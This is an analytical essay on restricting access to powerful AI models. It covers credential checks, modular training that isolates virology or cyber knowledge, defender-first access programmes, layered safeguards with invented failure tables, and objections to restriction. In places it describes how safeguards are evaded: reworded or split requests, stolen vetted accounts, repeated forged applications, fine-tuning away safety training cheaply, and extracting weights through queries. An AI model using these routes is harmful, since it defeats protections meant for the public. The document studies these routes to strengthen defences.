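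Under Wybitul's rule, the system refuses such requests by default and releases an answer only if the user's credentials meet the requirement for the answer's risk category. The system classifies what the model is writing, so rewording the question doesn't help if the answer still contains restricted virology.

The first version of Wybitul's paper proposed two tiers. Everyday questions and general programming would require no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require institutional verification, in which an outside company checks the user's work email and asks an authorised representative of the institution to confirm the affiliation. The revised paper replaced this with the three-level scheme for pathogen biology described earlier. The student in the virology example might pass under the first version but not the second, because a university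 could confirm that she studies there.

Under the two-tier scheme, the model would begin to answer the question about surface proteins while the system classified the topic as advanced virology and checked the user's credentials. If the user was a verified researcher, the system would let the answer continue and log it. Otherwise, it would stop the answer and explain which verification was missing. If the system could not classify the topic with confidence, it would let the answer continue but log it in more detail for later review.

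Experts would have to draw up the categories. Wybitul suggests breaking work on a dangerous pathogen into parts, such as obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and operating the equipment, and rating each part by how often people use it for harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent because it lists the ingredients of some weapons as well as the weapons. Some harmful projects may not divide this way, since every part might also be essential to ordinary research.

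The most persuasive argument for the proposal is that it could reduce over-refusal. If a provider required credentials only for requests it would otherwise refuse, no legitimate user would lose an answer and some would gain one. The effect on safety is less certain, because anyone who passed the check could get answers that the provider previously refused to everyone. The check therefore has to stop nearly all attackers.

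Reducing under-refusal takes answers away from people who now get them. To estimate how often this would happen, Wybitul imagined a crude system that demands verification for every question about pathogens. He searched the topics of a million conversations with Claude for words such as "virus" and "immune" and found that 0.85% would be affected. For comparison, he cites an existing classifier system that wrongly refuses harmless queries at a rate of about 0.5%. The 0.85% figure may seem acceptable to a provider, but it is an average over all users, and a microbiology student might meet the check in most of her conversations.

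Credentials don't reveal intent, and an attacker may hold a genuine biosafety certificate. The scheme still works well if attackers are much rarer among certificate holders than among the general public, and if the few who do hold certificates fear being traced. Wybitul expects ordinary identity checks, which he prices at under $2 per user, to work mainly through that fear and through the records they leave for investigators. Both conditions plausibly hold for work with dangerous pathogens, where few people qualify and their institutions know them. They are less likely to hold in computer security, where many capable defenders work alone and have no comparable certificate.

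### Building the categories into the model

A credential is useful only if the system can identify which answers require one. The safest method would be to train a separate model for each kind of user, so that a model for students, for example, never learned advanced virology. Wybitul considers this impractical because a provider might need dozens of models. Output classifiers are available now, but they share the weaknesses of other content filters. He therefore proposed training the model itself to identify restricted answers, using a method called gradient routing.

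A language model learns by predicting text. After each prediction, the training program calculates how each weight contributed to the error and uses the resulting quantities, called gradients, to adjust the weights slightly and reduce the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler, Wybitul and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradients by numbers that depend on the training example. Multiplying by one leaves a gradient unchanged, and multiplying by zero stops the example from changing that part of the network. In a simple test on handwritten digits, the researchers directed 0 to 4 into the upper half of a network's internal code and 5 to 9 into the lower half. A second network trained to redraw digits from the lower half could redraw only 5 to 9.

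The first version of Wybitul's paper applies the idea to virology in these steps:

1. The developer adds a small "expert module" for virology to the model, with a gate that can switch the module on.
2. During training, gradients from advanced virology texts change only the module, so the specialist knowledge should collect there.
3. A second training signal teaches the gate to open on those texts.
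4. When a user asks about viral surface proteins, the gate opens because the model needs the module to answer.
5. A program outside the model notices the open gate and checks the user's credentials, then lets the answer continue or stops it.

The revised version adds a step at the beginning. The developer would first use unlearning to remove the restricted knowledge from the old model, and then use distillation to train a new model, which has the expert modules, on the old model's outputs.

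The design is attractive because evading the gate defeats the attacker's purpose. Wording that keeps the gate closed also keeps the module switched off, so the attacker gets no specialist answer. This holds only if the module's knowledge is nowhere else in the model.

Wybitul reports no experiments, calls the gated design "entirely theoretical" and leaves several problems open. The gate may mistakenly open for harmless questions or stay closed for restricted ones. Developers must choose the categories before training, which makes it hard to add one after discovering a new danger. The system links real names to sensitive questions, and researchers in some countries can't get the required certificates.

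The evidence on gradient routing was also limited at that point. Cloud and colleagues trained a tiny model on children's stories, directed what it learned from stories about trees and forests into extra neurons, and deleted those neurons. The model got worse at such stories but not at others. They repeated the method on a model with 0.7 billion weights. They also found an effect they call absorption, in which what the model learns from related material collects in the chosen place even if nobody has labelled that material. When they directed the word "California" to one position in a network, "Oregon" and "Texas" became associated with that position too. Absorption would help with virology, because no developer can label every relevant sentence in the training data.

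Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related design on realistic subjects. They trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, and gave it separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each layer of the model adds up the outputs of a shared core and the modules:

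output = core(*h*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*h*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*h*)

Here *h* is the input to the layer, each *E* is a module, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if off. With four modules, one training run gives 16 combinations of abilities.

The researchers compared this with filtering, which means training a separate model for each kind of user and leaving out the restricted texts. They measured each model's knowledge of a subject by its compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the subject's texts equally well. A score of 1 means no loss, and a lower score means the model knows less. In a preliminary test on children's stories, retained topics scored 0.95 with modules and 0.96 with filtering, while one removed topic scored 0.61 and 0.65. The 800-million-weight model also came close to filtering on the realistic subjects, and it took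 a fifth as much training as five filtered models. The researchers then tried to restore the removed subjects by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens (words or parts of words). The modular model resisted about as well as the filtered ones, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of unlearning.

Modules removed subjects more effectively than filtering when half the training data had no labels. The removed subjects scored 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, a difference the researchers attribute to absorption.

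In their design, the provider would switch modules on or off for each deployment instead of using a gate that responds to questions, so the vaccine researcher's account could use the virology module while the student's and the attacker's could not. This improves on Wybitul's plan because the developer sorts subjects in the training data, where an attacker can't confuse the system by rewording a request. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) takes a similar approach to models made of many expert modules, hiding the private experts before the model's router chooses which experts to use. It cites recent attacks on routers as a reason not to rely on a learned router for security, and the same caution applies to Wybitul's learned gate.

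The hardest problem for all these designs is knowledge that belongs to both permitted and restricted subjects. For example, how antibodies recognise a virus is part of ordinary immunology as well as virology, so a model with its virology module off might still explain it from what the core has learned. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible in such cases. They also measured how well the models predict text, which is only a rough guide to how much the models would help an attacker. The separation improved as the models grew, but the largest had 5 billion weights. Nobody has shown that this improvement continues in the most advanced systems, or that the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

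### Giving defenders a head start

In computer security, restricting access to a model can have lasting value even if attackers will eventually get similar abilities. The restriction only has to last until defenders have repaired the flaws they find with the model. If an analyst uses a model to find and repair a flaw in her company's servers, an attacker who gets an equally good model six months later can't use that flaw against her.

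IAPS developed this into a strategy called differential access in a May 2025 report. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes the aim as giving defenders an advantage over attackers by shaping who gets AI tools for cybersecurity. Developers would promote low-risk abilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones, and restrict the riskiest to selected defenders. Some defenders should benefit even under the strictest approach. A blanket refusal does not meet this requirement because it denies the tools to defenders as well as attackers, and some attackers may build or steal their own.

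Ee and Kraprayoon, who co-wrote the 2025 report, reviewed the idea in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. They note that the 2025 report had suggested a small coalition of organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became Glasswing partners. They estimate that open-weight models usually lag the most advanced ones by about eight months. Attackers could also gain the ability through distillation or a rival state's own programme.

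Whether eight months is enough depends on how defenders use the time, and the early results were mixed. According to company figures carried by longform.social, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75, or about one in seven. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. A low figure was to be expected this early. By the industry convention Anthropic describes, finders usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, so many of the maintainers still had time to patch.

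Other evidence suggests that repairs can go faster. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports 2,100 patched vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security, a service that scans business customers' code and proposes repairs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because it isn't limited to serious flaws. But both fit the explanation that open-source maintainers, many of them short of time, are a bottleneck that access to a better model doesn't remove. Claude Security ran on Claude Opus 4.7 rather than the restricted Mythos, so those repairs didn't depend on exclusive access.

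Outsiders have had trouble checking how much of a lead Glasswing gave defenders. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* criticises Anthropic for withholding details and disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If Mythos is no better, the partners had little head start. After five months, the security company VulnCheck found AI tools valuable for discovering flaws but noted many discrepancies in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, and the dates in it did not show when each finding was added.

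The head start also went mainly to organisations that were already well defended. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* counts 12 major technology firms among Glasswing's launch partners and finds that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators seemed less involved. When the big firms repair their products, everyone who uses them benefits, but a hospital or water company also has its own old systems and few staff to fix them. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* warns that attackers may adopt AI faster than defenders.

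Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to use the delay to identify the most exposed defenders, fund tools that suit them, and send engineers to help install the tools. They cite UPGRADE, an American programme that is spending more than $40 million on finding and patching flaws in hospital systems and includes simulated hospitals for testing its tools. They think managed access complements this work but can't replace it.

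## The case for access control as one layer among several

A more modest view is that access control is necessary for managing some risks but is never enough on its own. A provider needs it when a vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same question, because no other safeguard lets the provider answer them differently. But it can't stop an attacker who passes the identity check, steals the model or gets help elsewhere. Supporters of this view therefore want to combine identity checks and access tiers with safeguards that fail in different ways.

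The Frontier Model Forum set out the industry's version of this view in its 2025 report on safeguards. The report mainly describes what the Forum's member companies do or are researching, so it is better evidence of their practices than of how well those practices work.

### Five kinds of safeguard

The Forum sorts safeguards into five kinds, each of which can do something the others can't:

| Kind | Example | What it adds | Limits the Forum admits |
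|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Leaving weapons-related texts out of the training data | The model has less to reveal, whoever is asking | The same knowledge serves medicine, and users can supply what is missing |
| Behavioural alignment | Training the model to refuse | Shapes the model's own decisions, including when it works unsupervised | Jailbreaks and fine-tuning can undo it, and too much of it blocks harmless requests |
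| Detection and intervention | Classifiers and human review | Responds to what a user is doing, and can follow it over time | Attackers can split a request into steps or across accounts, and monitoring intrudes on privacy |
| Access control | Identity checks, tiers and staged release | Treats two people differently when they send the same request | Checks burden legitimate users and require personal information |
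| Support for the wider ecosystem | Helping DNA suppliers to screen orders | Can stop people who never used the developer's model | Governments and other companies have to do most of the work |

Capability limitation would be the best complement to access control if it worked reliably. A thief who took over a researcher's account would get little from a model that had never learned the restricted virology. However, the Forum notes that a user can paste the missing material into a prompt. A model can also infer something dangerous from harmless texts, for example by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques. For now, developers rely more on safeguards applied once the model is in use.

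Some of those safeguards don't depend on the wording of a request. Probes are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. They need little compute and can sometimes detect a harmful answer whose text looks harmless, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model. Human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better than any classifier, but they are far too slow to read everything.

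Special access rules are needed mainly when a provider wants to give someone a version of a model with weaker safeguards. The Forum says a model with stronger refusal training might need fewer restrictions, and a separate tier may be unnecessary if the ordinary safeguards suit all the intended users. "Necessary for some risks" therefore refers to cases like the virology question.

Some kinds of access control are better established than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) says that developers already use access control widely for language models, and that some members' safety frameworks include staged release and blocking by country. But it lists user verification as experimental or proposed, whereas every member's framework includes refusal training and automated monitoring. OpenAI began its programme for vetted cybersecurity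 users about six months after the taxonomy came out.

### What access control depends on

An identity check protects a hosted model only while outsiders have no copy of the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, treats security for the weights as a separate line of defence.

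Much of the work of protecting the weights happens inside the company, because many employees handle them during training. Shah and colleagues propose giving each person access only while they need it, requiring security keys, and having a dedicated team monitor how people use their access. Other software would reach the model through a narrow interface, which engineers can defend more easily than the weights file itself. Keeping the weights encrypted while the model runs would help even against an intruder who had broken into the servers, but the practical way to do this depends on special hardware.

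An attacker can also learn about the weights through the API. Shah and colleagues cite research in which repeated queries to a model revealed approximate weights or details of its design, and they list distillation as another possible route. Limits on queries slow both methods, so security also depends on access control. The Forum's report leaves out organisational security, so a developer using the five kinds of safeguard as a checklist would have to add protection against theft.

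Access control also can't act on anything that happens away from the model. Once an attacker has instructions for making a virus, closing their account doesn't remove the instructions. The attacker still needs materials, though, and may try to order DNA. Suppliers that screen their orders compare each sequence with databases of dangerous ones and check that the customer has a legitimate purpose. It makes little difference to this screening whether the customer learned the method from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. In a forum post, *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, Ben_N (2026) argues that such physical choke points should come first because they can work even when the controls on models fail.

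DNA screening also has gaps. When the Forum published its biology paper, the law did not require screening, and some suppliers did not do it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that screening against lists is likely to fail as AI advances. An attacker can also split an order among several suppliers, much as they might split a chatbot request into innocent-looking questions. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* recommends a central system to detect split orders, along with mandatory screening of sequences and customers.

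Cybersecurity has no close equivalent, because an attacker who gets working code from a model doesn't need to order anything. As an outer layer, Shah and colleagues propose using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly, so that the code has less to attack. But patching depends on the overstretched maintainers and hospital staff described above, so this layer is less dependable than the one in biology.

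Finally, software can enforce a rule only after somebody has written it. A server can require a biosafety certificate before it releases an answer about surface proteins, but people have to decide whether that answer should need one. Shevlane saw much room for development in the "wider institutional framework" around structured access.

Banking shows what such a framework can add. American banks must have a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity, and they must report transactions above $10,000. Shah and colleagues recount that when customers began splitting payments to stay below the threshold, lawmakers made that a crime. An AI provider can close the account of a customer who splits up a dangerous request, but it can't make the tactic illegal.

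A rule can also require more than the software can do. In Ben_N's account, the American government used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models after concerns about a jailbreak. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were not "US persons", so it had to restrict access for everybody. With better identity checks, it could have restricted only the users the rule covered.

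### When layers fail together

The main argument for layers is that harm is less likely when several safeguards must fail before it can occur. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If harm requires all ten to fail, and they fail independently, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 10%, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. The paper is about making AI systems safe in themselves, but the reasoning applies equally to misuse.

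A hosted model might have three layers. Suppose that an identity check lets through 10% of attackers, a classifier misses 10% of those, and monitoring misses 20% of the rest. If the three are independent, the share of attackers who succeed is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

Now suppose that 1% of attackers hold a stolen vetted account, which passes the identity check and is exempt from the classifier. Only monitoring can stop them, so they add 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.2 percentage points, to the overall success rate. The other 99% succeed about as often as before, so the overall rate doubles to about 0.4%, even though each layer is as effective as it was.

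The same invented figures show which improvements are worth making:

| Assumptions | Successful attackers per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 200 |
| 1% of attackers hold a stolen vetted account | 398 |
| The same, with a classifier that misses 5% instead of 10% | 299 |
| The same, with monitoring that misses 10% instead of 20% | 199 |
| 1% hold a stolen vetted account, and nobody monitors vetted accounts | 1,198 |
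| No stolen accounts, but everyone who passes the identity check is exempt from the classifier | 2,000 |

If layers fail independently, halving the failures of any one layer halves the number of successful attackers. Once some attackers have stolen accounts, a better classifier helps much less than better monitoring, because the classifier doesn't screen requests from those accounts. The table supports the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation to monitor users with relaxed safeguards more closely. But the Forum also says that controls without detailed monitoring may suit vetted users who handle classified or sensitive information. These users may have good reasons for wanting privacy, but someone who stole one of their accounts would face almost no further obstacles.

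The last row doesn't involve theft. Tiers link the layers by design, because providers vet users in order to relax the classifier for them. Anyone who fools the identity check therefore also weakens the classifier. For some models, approval under OpenAI's Daybreak Blue removes the system-level screening. A provider can keep the layers more independent by relaxing the classifier only for the topics a user needs, so that an account stolen from a vaccine researcher would give no help with nerve agents.

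Stolen weights are the extreme case because none of the three layers would apply. If one attacker in 200 could get a copy of the model, that would add about 500 successes per 100,000, more than all the attackers in the second row.

The calculation also overstates the protection from layering because it assumes each attacker tries only once. If an identity check accepts one forged application in ten, and the provider doesn't notice repeated applications, an attacker who submits ten has a 65% chance of passing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares layered defence to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection, none of which is perfect alone. Unlike a virus, however, an attacker looks for the weakest account. The report also cautions that layered defence is unlikely to be enough by itself because it focuses on preventing accidents.

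Some layers are more likely than others to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write and test software, cites evidence that different AI models make more similar errors as they become more capable. A chatbot and a classifier built from similar models may therefore misread the same disguised request. A passport check is not vulnerable in the same way, because a prompt that fools a model doesn't help anyone forge a passport. This is the best reason to include access control even if it is fairly easy to fool. As Dung and Mai point out, a safeguard that fails in unusual circumstances can be more useful than a stronger one that fails along with the rest.

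Identity checks and safeguards outside the company can still fail together. The Forum's biology paper says that stolen identities can defeat checks on a model's users, and that stolen credentials or shell companies can defeat checks on buyers of biological materials and equipment. An attacker with one convincing false identity might pass both. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* adds that future AI systems may help attackers get around DNA screening. If so, an attacker who got past the checks on a model could use it to get past the screening too.

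One layer can make another less effective. The Forum's biology paper notes that an outright refusal may prompt an attacker to change approach, which makes the misuse harder to detect. Monitoring may then work better if the system answers a suspicious request and quietly records it, provided the answer itself does no harm.

### Whether the claim can be tested

The claim that access control should be "one layer among several" is close to a truism when stated loosely. Hardly anyone proposes relying on identity checks alone, and Shevlane said that controls on use need protection against theft. A developer could also apply the phrase to almost any set of safeguards, however weak.

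The claim is specific if the developer states which layer covers which failure and how much risk is left. For the virology question, the developer might say that refusal training and a classifier stop open requests from ordinary accounts, the certificate stops attackers who disguise their requests but can't show any qualification, monitoring catches stolen accounts, and DNA screening stops some of the people who got an answer anyway. Someone could then point out that no layer covers a certified researcher who already works with the virus, asks ordinary-looking questions and doesn't need to order DNA. The developer would have to add a safeguard for that person, such as vetting by the laboratory, or accept the risk openly.

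Both parts of the claim that access control is necessary but not sufficient could be false. Access control would be unnecessary for a given risk if removing the identity checks left the risk unchanged, and it would be sufficient if the checks alone brought the risk below an acceptable level. OpenAI's August test examined another layer, system-level screening, in a similar way.

According to the Forum, developers test layers both separately and together because safeguards that work individually may fail in combination. Many give testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, including looser rate limits or the weights. But the Forum's biology paper does not say which combination of safeguards is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure how well safeguards resist new attacks. Shah and colleagues recommend combining several methods of detecting misuse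 because the methods' failures are "somewhat decorrelated", but note that research had not yet measured the benefit.

### Estimating the risk that remains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already have to write them. The Forum cites a report on Claude 4 in which Anthropic described its safeguards, explained why it considered the remaining risk low enough, and listed what it had to keep doing for the safeguards to stay effective.

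Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through an imaginary case in detail. They treat safeguards as a cost in time, which avoids the mistake of giving each attacker a single attempt. Their formula for the expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker who spends time *t* succeeds. The developer estimates *R* without the model and again with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the risk the model adds.

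Safeguards reduce *R* by making each step take longer. Suppose an attacker needs 30 answers and can use three a day. With an unprotected model, that takes ten days. If getting around the safeguards adds 40 days, the attacker needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and anyone who would give up after a month won't reach it.

To find out how long evasion takes, the developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get harmful answers out of the model. When the system would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds time to their score instead. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check, and experts estimate the time for illegal methods that the team can't try. The developer can then treat the identity check as a delay and compare it with the delay from any other layer.

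The method also accounts for safeguards that weaken over time. Clymer and colleagues simulated the discovery of a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any request. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, so a developer who could respond within one month would act in time. That margin would disappear if attackers needed only a few answers or could act within days. The paper leaves such threats as an open problem.

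Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and its list of safeguards has no trusted tier, so it leaves out misuse through stolen vetted accounts. It also assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards, which presupposes that the weights are secure. A developer with a programme like Daybreak would need a separate calculation for its vetted users. More generally, Shah and colleagues note that red teams can measure how hard it is to get a dangerous answer, but researchers can't yet say with much confidence how that difficulty translates into overall risk.

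Another approach is to ask experts for the overall figure. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. These were the median answers from the specialists:

| Scenario | Chance in 2028 |
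|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with closed weights, safeguards against jailbreaks and mandatory screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

If these estimates are right, the combined measures would remove roughly nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. That supports using layers, since the package included controls both on the model and outside it. It is weaker evidence for access control in particular. Closed weights are a form of access control, but the package didn't single out identity checks or trusted tiers, so the figures don't show what these would add.

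The estimates are also opinions about events that have never happened. Most of the specialists expected no model to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. They may have judged safeguards better than AI progress, but the study gives no way to check. The 0.4% figure also depends on every frontier model having closed weights, so it doesn't apply if a developer publishes the weights of a model that can give the same help.

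## The case against relying on restricted access

The specialists who estimated the risk at 0.4% assumed that every developer of a leading model would keep its weights private. Some critics doubt that developers will. Others object to restricted access even when it works, arguing that it can drive people to models nobody monitors and that it gives a few companies too much power. They also argue that it excludes people who can't produce the right documents and exposes the private work of approved users.

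### Moving risk out of sight

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting models can undermine the safety it is meant to protect. He advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes from the position of countries that can't train advanced models. He cites research that found public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing) in only 39 countries. Of these, 30 offered the processors that AI needs, and China and the United States together had nearly as many such regions as the rest of the world. An organisation elsewhere can download a small open-weight model and adapt it on ordinary servers, but without one it has to send its data to a foreign provider.

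The argument runs as follows:

1. If governments or developers restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, people still want to use AI.
2. Some use tools without permission, which Gomes calls shadow AI. Others become more dependent on foreign cloud companies or turn to providers outside Western regulation.
3. Activity therefore moves from places where somebody could audit part of it to places with hardly any oversight.
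4. Restriction also leaves a technical weakness in place, because anyone who can fine-tune a model can strip out its safeguards, even if the model is hosted.
5. Governments should therefore concentrate on the conditions under which models run, and less on who may download them.

The fourth step has the best evidence. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. The attack also worked on Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta. But OpenAI can screen the examples that customers submit, close an account or withdraw the service, whereas Meta can't recall the copies of Llama-2. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can undo the safety training of hosted models too, but not that hosting a model is as risky as publishing it.

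The evidence that restrictions displace risk is weaker. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The smuggling shows that people evade chip controls, which counts against Gomes's own proposal because it relies on chips. The employees were evading their employers' rules, and many of the tools were probably hosted chatbots that the providers could still monitor. Neither shows what people do when a developer keeps a model's weights private or asks for identification. Gomes's conclusion also mentions people switching to foreign APIs, but the paper gives no figures.

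Whether displacement makes things worse depends on how many attackers switch to other models and how well the provider was monitoring them. Suppose 100 people would misuse a hosted model open to everybody, and the provider would catch 50 of them. The provider then adds an identity check. If 60 people give up and 40 switch to a downloaded model, which the provider can't monitor, the number who go uncaught falls from 50 to 40. If only 30 give up and 70 switch, the number rises to 70, which is worse than having no check.

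They don't show that the provider should publish the weights, because then nobody would monitor any of the 100. Gomes's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning against making hosted models too hard to use. He accepts that restrictions can reduce risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel the gain if users have no supervised alternative. He expects that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity where somebody can audit it. That alternative is itself a form of access control, and a generous trusted access programme would be an example of it.

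### Governing how models run

Gomes's threat taxonomy matches five threats with measures at four levels. Several of the hardware measures use attestation, in which a chip or machine produces a signed record of what it is running.

| Threat | Hardware | Software | Institutions | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards by fine-tuning | Signed logs of training; limits on computing without attestation | Safety tests before release and after changes | Compulsory red-teaming; norms for release | Product liability for those who deploy altered models |
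| Copying a model, including by distillation | Protected areas of a processor for the weights | Watermarks and fingerprints | Registers of models' origins; licensing | Intellectual property claims |
| Secret large-scale use | Attestation; a block on duplicate running copies | Metered APIs and monitoring | Audits and reporting duties | Liability for platforms that host it |
| Evading sanctions | Location checks | None listed | Enforcement of export controls | Penalties for suppliers and intermediaries |
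| Large-scale misuse for weapons or cyberattacks | Limits on computing without attestation | Filters on answers; limits on uses | Safety standards; incident reports | Criminal and civil liability |

The taxonomy supports Gomes's claim that no single level covers every threat. It doesn't evaluate how well any of the measures work. It also leaves out identity checks and access tiers, so it can't show whether governing hardware would work better than vetting users.

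Gomes proposes three initial rules. Machines would log any training run above a set amount of computing. The most capable models would run only as registered copies on machines with attestation. Those machines would also have to report regularly that they were following the rules, or lose some of their functions.

The first rule misses the threat that Gomes considers most important. He criticises European law because removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to trigger the law's duties, but a run that costs less than $0.20 would also fall below his own threshold for logging. An attacker could then use the altered model on a home computer, which Gomes says is now practical for many small models. The second rule would do more, but it moves the restriction from the download to the computer, and a model that runs only on approved machines is no longer open in the usual sense.

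Gomes's proposal would also require somebody to control the approved machines, which raises the same question about power as a provider's list of approved users. He acknowledges that governments could use such controls to watch legitimate researchers or shut out competitors. He wants several parties to approve any enforcement action, logs to be open to independent audit, rules to expire unless renewed, and civil society groups to have formal seats.

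### Companies as gatekeepers

The company that decides who may use a hosted model usually also sells it. It might favour large customers, exclude competitors or exaggerate a danger to make its product seem more impressive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of this kind of exaggeration in April 2026, after it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, in the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset at OpenAI*.

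HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, citing Business Insider, reports that Altman called the restriction "fear-based marketing". He compared Anthropic to a company that says it has built a bomb and then offers $100 million shelters to customers of its choosing. He also said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group. But he granted that some safety concerns were legitimate and that very dangerous models would need to be released differently.

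By the end of the month OpenAI had announced that it would restrict a cybersecurity model of its own, GPT-5.5-Cyber. La Opinión's *OpenAI hace lo mismo que criticó* (2026) reports that applicants had to show their credentials and explain what they wanted the model for. OpenAI had been vetting cybersecurity users since February, so the restriction didn't reverse its policy, although it did contradict its rhetoric, as the newspaper points out. The companies differed more in scale. La Opinión says Anthropic had admitted about 50 organisations, while OpenAI planned to start with hundreds of users and expand to thousands. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) puts Anthropic's figure at around 40.

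There is also evidence that Mythos's abilities were real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that the number of serious software flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above a 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Some of the increase may have come from other models or from more people looking for flaws, but it is hard to explain as marketing alone.

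A developer that restricts a model because of a real danger may also have a commercial motive. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom among the first partners. Anthropic gave participants $100 million in credits for using Mythos and donated $4 million to open-source security. The partners were supposed to check important open-source software as well as their own, so comparing the two sums overstates how much the program favored them. But companies of that size are also valuable customers for an AI developer, and outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic chose them for security or commercial reasons.

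### Handing the decision to somebody else

Shevlane anticipates the objection about power and replies that publishing a model lets people use it without giving them a say over how others use it. He adds that people use "democratisation" to mean both wider use and a say over use, and that the two can conflict because a community can't enforce shared rules on a model that anyone can download and alter. He suggests a central platform that hosts models from many developers, with a body of experts making consistent decisions about access. Governments could lose access if they wanted a model for political repression.

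This reply shows that publishing a model doesn't give the public control over it, but neither does restricting access until somebody sets up the body that Shevlane describes. In the meantime, users lose the freedom to use the model as they like and get no say over it in return.

Shevlane's other reply, that free access mainly helps people who are already powerful, also works better for some technologies than others. He compares AI to handcuffs, which help the police most because only the police have the legal power to make arrests. But a hospital doesn't need special authority to look for flaws in its own software, so it could benefit from a freely available security model. Attackers could benefit too, which is why access is restricted.

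In June 2026, the American government took over some of these decisions. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the Trump administration. On the same day, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers, two weeks after effectively banning it. OpenAI called its arrangement temporary and said such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default". An executive order earlier that month had called for the government to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was officially voluntary, and the government hadn't finished working out the process.

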